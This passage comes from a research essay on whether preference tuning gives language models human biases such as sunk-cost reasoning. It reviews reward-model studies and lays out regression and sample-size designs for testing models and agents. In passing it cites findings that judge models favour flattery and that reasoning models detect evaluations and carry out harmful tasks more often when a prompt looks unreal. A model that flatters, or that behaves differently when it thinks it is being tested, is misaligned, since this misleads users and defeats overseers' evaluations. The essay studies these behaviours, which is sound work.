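Developers could instead try to help raters before they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports human studies on whether researchers can influence how people express preferences, so that their choices better fit the model of preference that training assumes. For sunk costs, this could mean explaining the forward-value rule to raters. Raters would still make the final choice, but the developer would decide what to teach them. One explanation might not be enough, since the people in BIT's trial showed no sign of applying Pip's advice to a new case.

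### Lists, jargon and flattery

Preference tuning might also pass on human biases indirectly. If reward models favour answers that sound human, tuning will make a model write more like a person, and the model may come to make decisions more like a person too. However, studies of real preferences provide little evidence that human-sounding answers are preferred.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. All five are common in text that language models write, so favouring them does not clearly show a preference for text that sounds human.

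To test each feature separately, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in that feature and little else. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by filling it with technical terms, and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, not a rewrite and the original, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. They made pairs for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

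The researchers compared the human majority's choices with those of four public reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. The preference models disagreed with the majority on an average of 39.4% of these pairs, only moderately better than the 50% expected by chance. Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs. They agreed most about lists, which people also liked.

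A reward model can turn a slight preference into a consistent ranking. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the four reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the cases where only one answer had it. Fitting that preference exactly requires a reward only 0.18 higher for jargon. But if two answers are otherwise identical, the one with jargon will then score higher every time, although raters would choose it little more than half the time.

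Bharadwaj and colleagues count which answer scores higher but ignore the size of the gap, so some of the 39.4% may come from this effect rather than from a failure to learn what raters want. Other results still suggest that reward models rely too much on surface features. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's.

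A reward model's ranking of two answers does not show how far apart their scores are. If raters chose sunk-cost answers 55% of the time, the reward model might rank those answers first in every closely matched pair. The size of the score gap determines how far tuning would then move the language model.

The commercial judge models preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for the reward models. A developer who replaces human raters with a general-purpose model may therefore introduce a preference that the humans didn't have.

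The researchers reduced the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by training the reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer displayed the unwanted feature. But for sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured flattery slightly less than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. If a reward model had no sunk-cost bias to begin with, a similar correction could train it to penalise good reasons for continuing.

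### Human tone and familiar wording

In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured directly whether preferred answers sound more human. They used GPT-2 to calculate how much more probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". A greeting such as "Hello!" scores high, and a string of computer code scores low.

In all five preference datasets studied, the preferred answers sounded slightly less human on average than the rejected ones, by 1% to 4%. On greetings, the preferred answers sounded 3% more human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

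This is good evidence against a general preference for human-sounding answers, but weaker evidence that people dislike them. Raters may care only about content, and a better answer may sound impersonal because it gets to the point. Cheng and colleagues tuned a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human and showed people its answers beside the original model's. People preferred the new answers in 40% of cases and the original ones in 36%, a difference that was not significant.

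There is also some evidence that models adopt the tone raters prefer. Tuning the same Llama model on 500 preference pairs, chosen at random rather than for tone, made it sound less human. The researchers used a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

Raters seem to prefer familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, using base models to calculate how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated the more helpful of its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its difference in predictability from the other answer was one standard deviation above the average than when it was one below.

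In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Those pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which Cheng and colleagues also used. Even in the matched pairs, a clearly written answer could be both more predictable and more helpful, so raters may not be rewarding familiarity itself.

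If it is, the effect on sunk-cost answers depends on what the base model already does. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the answer's real usefulness plus α log p, where p is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The best solution for tuning becomes

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β).

Suppose a question allows only two replies, "continue" and "stop", which raters find equally useful, and α equals β. The exponent is then 2. If the base model says "continue" 60% of the time because of a sunk cost, tuning raises this to 69%. If it says so 10% of the time, tuning lowers it to about 1%. A preference for familiar text therefore strengthens whichever reply was already more common, even if raters have no opinion about sunk costs. The study's estimates of α concern average predictability per token, so they can't be used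 directly in this formula, which applies to whole answers.

The findings on tone and familiarity are compatible. Ordinary web text scores lower than chatbot answers on Cheng and colleagues' measure of how human a text sounds. A base model trained largely on such text may well assign a higher probability to an impersonal answer than to a chatty one.

Training a model to write in a certain way doesn't necessarily make it prefer that kind of writing when it judges other models' work. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of models with about 7 billion parameters from pretraining through instruction and preference tuning. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Tuning made the stories easier for an unrelated model to predict, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But when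 the researchers asked which story was better, no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. Because they used only ten story prompts, they could not rule out a shift of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

These judges were prompted language models rather than reward models, and the task involved stories rather than decisions. The result is still a reason to test a model's answers and judgments separately, because a tuned model might reject sunk-cost reasoning when it compares two pieces of advice but use it when it writes its own.

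### Sounding human and deciding as humans do

None of these measures of style can detect a sunk-cost effect, because tone and decision can vary independently. A chatbot might follow the forward-value rule in a reply that sounds human, such as "I know how much this shop means to you, but the money is gone either way, so let it go." An impersonal business report might commit the sunk-cost fallacy by recommending that a company complete a project because it has already spent 90% of the budget.

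Tuned models can also show biases that people mostly lack, such as the strong preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in chat models. A model can therefore become more like a helpful assistant in style without making more human decisions. A reward model that scored the business report higher than the chatbot's advice would appear to reward less human answers, even though it was rewarding a human error.

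## How to test a model for sunk-cost reasoning

A test for sunk-cost reasoning has to vary how much someone has already spent, keep future costs and benefits the same, and use a decision that could go either way. Few published experiments do all three. Researchers can build a test that does with a set of short scenarios, a regression and a few thousand answers, and they can adapt it to agents and to models at different stages of training.

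### A decision with a known forward value

Suppose a company owns a half-built control system for a warehouse. Finishing it will cost 3 million dollars. An outside engineer estimates a 50% chance that the finished system will work, in which case it will save the company X million. If it doesn't work, it will be worthless. The company could instead stop now and sell the parts for 1 million. In millions, the forward-value advantage of continuing is

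V = 0.5X − 3 − 1.

If X is 8, V is zero, so the two options are equally good. If X is 6, continuing is worse than stopping by an average of 1 million.

One sentence describes the past investment. It gives the contractor's bill so far as 0, 2, 5 or 10 million dollars and says the company can't recover any of it. The system is in the same state whatever the bill was. Several amounts are better than two, because an effect that appears only between 0 and 2 million may be a response to free work rather than to the size of the investment. Huang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Garland that found the sunk-cost effect in people across investments of different sizes.

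The options should be close to equally attractive. Otherwise, a past investment can change a model's probabilities without changing its answers, as happened in a recent test of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev on Arkes and Blumer's original task and an edited version. Jev declined to invest in all 2,000 answers, so a count of answers gives a bias score of zero. But in the original task, the average probability of investing rose from 1.0% without a past investment to 5.9% or 7.1% with one, depending on the order of the options. In the edited task, it rose from 0.0% to just over 9%.

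When a question strongly favors one answer, a large response to past spending can appear as a change of only a few percentage points. An increase from 1.0% to between 5.9% and 7.1% multiplies the odds by six to eight. The same change in odds would raise 50% to between 86% and 88%. This is an extrapolation, and sunk costs may not explain the whole effect, because the last million buys a better plane in one of Arkes and Blumer's versions than in the other.

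A model that avoids risk may refuse to continue even when V is zero and the options are equal on paper. Researchers can therefore run a small pilot without any past investment, find the value of X at which the model continues about half the time, and centre the test on that value.

### Fitting the response to past spending

Let S be the amount already spent, in millions. Logistic regression estimates how V and S change the odds of continuing:

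P(continue) = logistic(a + b × V + c × S), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number a is the model's general tendency to continue, b is its response to future gains, and c is its response to past spending. A chooser who ignores sunk costs has c = 0. The ratio c/b is the amount of future gain that would affect the model's choice as much as one unit of past spending does.

Suppose b is 0.8 and c is 0.04, both per million. Then c/b is 0.05, so each million already spent counts for as much as 50,000 dollars of future gain. Ten million spent offsets an expected future loss of 0.5 million. With a at zero, the model would continue as follows:

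| Forward-value advantage of continuing | Nothing spent | 10 million spent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| −0.5 million | 40.1% | 50.0% | 9.9 |
| −2 million | 16.8% | 23.1% | 6.3 |
| −5 million | 1.8% | 2.7% | 0.9 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the bias score falls from 9.9 points to 0.9 as continuing becomes a worse choice. Comparing bias scores from two studies can therefore be misleading if one study used more hopeless projects than the other. The ratio c/b avoids this problem.

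The regression also separates sunk-cost reasoning from a general tendency to continue. A model with that tendency has a high a, but if c is zero, it continues just as often when little has been spent as when a lot has. If b is close to zero, the model isn't responding to the costs and benefits in the story, so c/b is meaningless and a c of zero isn't evidence of good judgement.

Some reasoning models will calculate V and almost always choose the better option. Their b is very large, so past spending can affect their choices only when V is close to zero. When V is exactly zero, preferring to continue does no harm, just as it does no harm to prefer the more expensive of two identical TV dinners. The test should therefore include cases where continuing has a small expected loss, to find out whether the model would accept that loss because of past spending.

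A model's habit may also weaken as following it costs more. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), 37.5% of simulated participants played by ChatGPT and Qwen followed a human preference when doing so cost nothing, and the preference weakened as the cost rose. The regression already predicts fewer decisions to continue as V falls, but adding a V × S term would let researchers detect whether c also shrinks.

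### Controls and what they exclude

| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Say that the company can't recover the money, and give every version the same resale value | The idea that expensive work left more to sell |
| Keep the remaining cost and the share of work completed the same | A real advantage from being nearly finished |
| At every amount, attribute the original decision to the model's role in half of the items and to a predecessor in the rest | Confusion between the amount spent and responsibility for spending it |
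| State the chance of success and where the estimate comes from | Past spending as evidence about the project |
| Invent the company, the product and the figures | Recall of the airline story and its published result |
| Leave out "sunk cost", "fallacy" and any remark about which option is better | A textbook verdict, or obedience to a hint |
| Use many wordings, reverse the order of the options, and ask half the time whether to cancel | The influence of one phrase, a favoured position or a habit of answering "no" |
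| Give the model no persona, or only a job title with no personal stake | A stubborn character, or a selfish reason to continue |

Stating the odds is especially important for language models, because changing one number in a prompt can also change what they infer about other conditions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on these models, describes a pricing experiment by Gui and Toubia (2023). When the prompt raised a product's price from 5 to 8 dollars, the model also inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed, so its probability of buying at first rose with the price. A model could similarly infer from a 10-million-dollar bill that the project is important or that the contractor is good.

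Fixing these background facts in the prompt makes them unusually prominent, as Lin also notes. A story full of stated odds and resale values may become an arithmetic exercise. Researchers can check whether the model infers a project's chance of success from past spending by asking it, in separate conversations, to estimate that chance at each level of spending. They can also run some items without the stated odds. If c is above zero only in those items, the model is probably treating spending as information, which may be reasonable.

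Invented content matters because a model that solves a famous problem may still fail a new one. Imperatrice and colleagues also asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times with the well-known story and incorrectly all 500 times with an adapted one, although the same rule of probability gives the answer to both.

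Even when a prompt doesn't name the fallacy, a model may recognise the sunk-cost test and give the textbook answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* cites evidence that reasoning models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, for example by carrying out harmful tasks up to twice as often when a prompt looks unreal. A partial remedy is to place the decision in ordinary work, with the contractor's bill in a spreadsheet and the engineer's estimate in an email. Researchers can then ask the model in a new conversation whether each item looks like a test, and compare c between the items it says look like tests and the rest.

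A strong persona can determine a model's choices so completely that a test can't detect any other effect. In another experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a scripted character either did or didn't do the model a favour before asking for something costly. With an agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B always complied, and with a disagreeable one it almost never did, whether or not it had received the favour, so the experiment could not measure reciprocity. Giving the model the persona of a founder who never gives up could spoil a sunk-cost test in the same way.

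A sunk-cost test needs many wordings because small changes in phrasing or layout can change a model's answers. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), the estimated effect of assertive phrasing on models' answers was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on which of three prompts the researchers used. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), models changed their choice at least once on an average of 10.5% of statements when given three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% when given the same wording three times. Lin reports that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. When Imperatrice and colleagues swapped the order of two options in a question about reducing risk, Jev chose the more effective programme in 65.6% of its answers, down from 99.6%.

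*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used 20 to 40 handwritten templates for each bias and produced 500 to 1,000 questions from them by automated rewriting. A program that fills gaps in a template should fill each shared gap once and copy the result into both versions, as Malberg and colleagues did, so that only the intended sentence differs.

Refusals and unreadable answers need a separate count for each version, because dropping them can make the samples incomparable. In an experiment on dividing points between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused up to 23.8% of the tasks without a persona but fewer than 5% with one. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that the program reading the answers at first recorded the refusals as unreadable because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

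### How many answers a test needs

The standard calculation sets a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If two versions have true continuation rates p₁ and p₂, and δ is the difference between them, the number of independent answers needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Near a 50% continuation rate, the bracketed term is about 0.5, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 answers per version. Detecting the 9.9-point gap in the worked example takes about 390. With 160 answers per version, as in PsyAgentBench's sunk-cost test, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free Python library that performs this calculation.

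The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. As with PsyAgentBench's single scenarios, repeated answers to one story measure the response to that story precisely but give little information about other stories. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) says that analysing such answers as if each came from a different participant is pseudoreplication, and advises basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

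If each prompt has m answers, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers from 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 5.15, to about 1,716 independent answers. The published margins of error should therefore have been about 2.3 times wider. Paraphrasing a story doesn't fully solve this problem, since the paraphrases share its content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit.

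A paired test does better than this factor suggests, because each story appears with both a small and a large past investment. If one story makes continuing less attractive in both versions, subtracting one rate from the other removes that influence. What remains is the variation in the effect itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of the same stories:

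number of stories = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

Here ω is how much the true effect varies between stories, K is the number of answers to each version of a story, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single answers. Each variance is about 0.25 when the rate is near 50%. Suppose the effect varies by 10 points from story to story (ω = 0.10) and researchers want to detect an average effect of 5 points.

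| Answers to each version of a story | Stories needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,600 | about 3,200 |
| 10 | about 190 | about 3,800 |
| 50 | about 63 | about 6,300 |

Asking each question more times reduces the number of stories needed, but never below 32 in this example. Ten answers to each version of 190 stories is a reasonable compromise, because writing stories takes longer than collecting answers. The regression should then let a and c vary from story to story. Using the same values for every story treats the chosen stories as the only ones of interest, an error that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls the fixed-effect fallacy.

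If a model answers without reasoning first, researchers can read the probability of each option instead of sampling answers. This removes the σ² terms from the formula, so 32 stories would be enough. This method would also have revealed how Jev's probabilities changed. Researchers still need to sample repeatedly from models that reason before answering, because each chain of reasoning may lead to a different choice.

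Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for sampling each question repeatedly. Miller warns that it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions. At temperature 0, for example, a past investment that raises the probability of continuing from 49% to 51% would change every answer, while one that raises it from 30% to 45% would change none.

To establish that a model ignores sunk costs, researchers need to show that any effect is too small to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. Xiao and Yu set a limit of 5 points before running their main experiments, and they counted two conditions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 1,710 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of passing that test,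 slightly more than it would need to detect a 5-point effect.

### Extending the test to agents

An agent test needs a neutral history that matches the dead-end history in form and length, like the one Xiao and Yu wrote. It also has to separate the effect of the amount spent from the effect of the information in the record. Making the dead end longer doesn't do this, because it changes both.

One solution is to keep the agent's history the same and change only the stated cost of its past searches. The context always contains the same ten failed searches, followed by a note that this route has produced nothing useful so far. The note says that those searches cost either 1 dollar or 100 dollars in total, and that every further search costs 1 dollar. Both totals should also be tested with the neutral history, because a large total might make an agent more careful with money whatever it has been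 working on. The sunk-cost effect is the increase in persistence on the failed route that the larger total causes after the dead-end history, minus any change it causes after the neutral one.

As in the written test, the decision has to be close. All nine models in Xiao and Yu's comparison always switched to the productive route when they had no history, so these tasks would not have revealed an influence that made switching more likely. The note could give the probability that each route contains the answer, set so that the agent switches about half the time. It should not include an instruction to continue from where the agent left off.

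The best measure is how many more searches the agent makes on the failed route. Counting switches would not distinguish an agent that persists from one that settles early on a wrong answer.

The documents also need checking, since a difference in style could steer the agent. Xiao and Yu showed 100 pairs of texts to Claude Haiku 4.5, each with one text from the productive route and one from the dead end, and asked which belonged to an unnamed class. It was right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also used language models in three other checks for incoherent or unanswerable tasks, and replaced six tasks that failed.

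If agents do the early work themselves, those still on the failed route after many steps are a selected group, as in the waiting tasks with mice and people. Ott and colleagues proposed a remedy for those tasks that would apply here too. At a random step, the program would give the agent a new, random estimate of the remaining work.

### Running the same items at every stage of training

To find where a bias comes from, researchers can give the same stories to an open model after pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and training on checkable tasks, and estimate a, b and c for each version. A base model may not follow a chat format, so researchers should give every version the questions as plain text and compare the probabilities of the two answers. In a separate run, they can let the later versions reason before answering.

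The ratio c/b is particularly useful because tuning can make a model more decisive in general. Suppose a base model has b = 0.2 and c = 0.01, and tuning raises them to 0.8 and 0.04. When V is zero, a past investment of 10 million adds 2.5 points to the base model's rate of continuing and 9.9 points to the tuned model's. The bias score roughly quadruples, but c/b is 0.05 both times. Tuning has made the model respond more strongly to everything in the story, including the past investment, but each million already spent still has the same effect on its choice as raising V by 50,000 dollars.

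The regression also distinguishes raters who respond to past spending from raters who favor perseverance regardless of it. In the earlier example, favoring perseverance was enough to raise the bias score from 5 to 17 points, but in the regression it would raise a and leave c unchanged.

### Scoring pairs of answers with a reward model

Researchers can use a reward model to test whether the training signal favours sunk-cost reasoning. For each story, they write two answers that recommend continuing and differ in one sentence. One answer says that stopping would waste the 10 million dollars already spent. The other has a sentence of the same length and tone that gives no reason to continue, such as that the project began in the spring. If the first answer scores higher on average across many stories, the reward model favours the appeal to past spending.

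The neutral sentence is necessary because adding any text may change the score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers with the same answers plus a statement of uncertainty. Before any correction, the share of cases in which the uncertain version scored higher ranged from 0.7% to 62.6% across five reward models and four sets of questions. An appeal to past spending might similarly lose points for sounding hesitant or gain them for sounding concerned.

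This comparison measures a taste for an argument, which is not quite the same as a taste for a decision. A reward model might penalise the sentence about waste and still prefer "continue" more strongly as the bill grows. To test the decision, researchers can keep two plain answers fixed, "continue" and "stop", and vary V and S in the question. They then fit the difference between the scores:

R(continue) − R(stop) = r₀ + r₁V + r₂S.

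Under the ideal solution for preference tuning, where β is the penalty for drifting, tuning adds this difference divided by β to the log odds of continuing. The response to past spending should therefore become

new c = old c + r₂ / β.

This lets researchers use the reward-model test to predict how the next stage of training will change c. If β is 0.1, an r₂ of 0.004 per million is enough to raise c from 0 to 0.04. For a past investment of 10 million, an r₂ that small corresponds to raters who choose "continue" 51% of the time instead of 50%. A direct study of raters would need about 39,000 judgments per version to detect that difference. A reward model usually gives the same score every time, so researchers need enough stories but don't need to repeat them. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the prediction is more reliable for the direction of the change than for its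 exact size.

Raters should still judge a sample of the pairs in which one answer appeals to past spending. If they prefer that answer and the reward model also scores it higher, the reward model probably learned the preference from human ratings. If only the reward model scores it higher, it may have learned to reward something else that often accompanies such appeals, such as sympathy.

| Result | Origin it points to |
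|---|---|
| c is above zero in the base model, and c/b stays about the same afterwards | Pretraining |
| c is near zero in a base model with a clear b, then rises at instruction tuning | The example answers |
| c rises at preference tuning, and r₂ is above zero | Raters' preferences, or what the reward model learned from them |
| a rises after training on checkable tasks, and c does not | Reward for finishing, which is persistence without a sunk-cost effect |
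| c rises after training on checkable tasks, but only in stories without stated odds | A learned link between past effort and success |

These results narrow down the possible causes but don't prove them, because developers often change the data, the method and the answer format at the same stage. The next step is to retrain the model with only that stage altered, as in cross-tuning. For preference tuning, this could mean training one version without the comparisons in which the preferred answer uses past spending as a reason, and another without the same number of comparisons chosen at random. Each version again needs to be trained with several random seeds.
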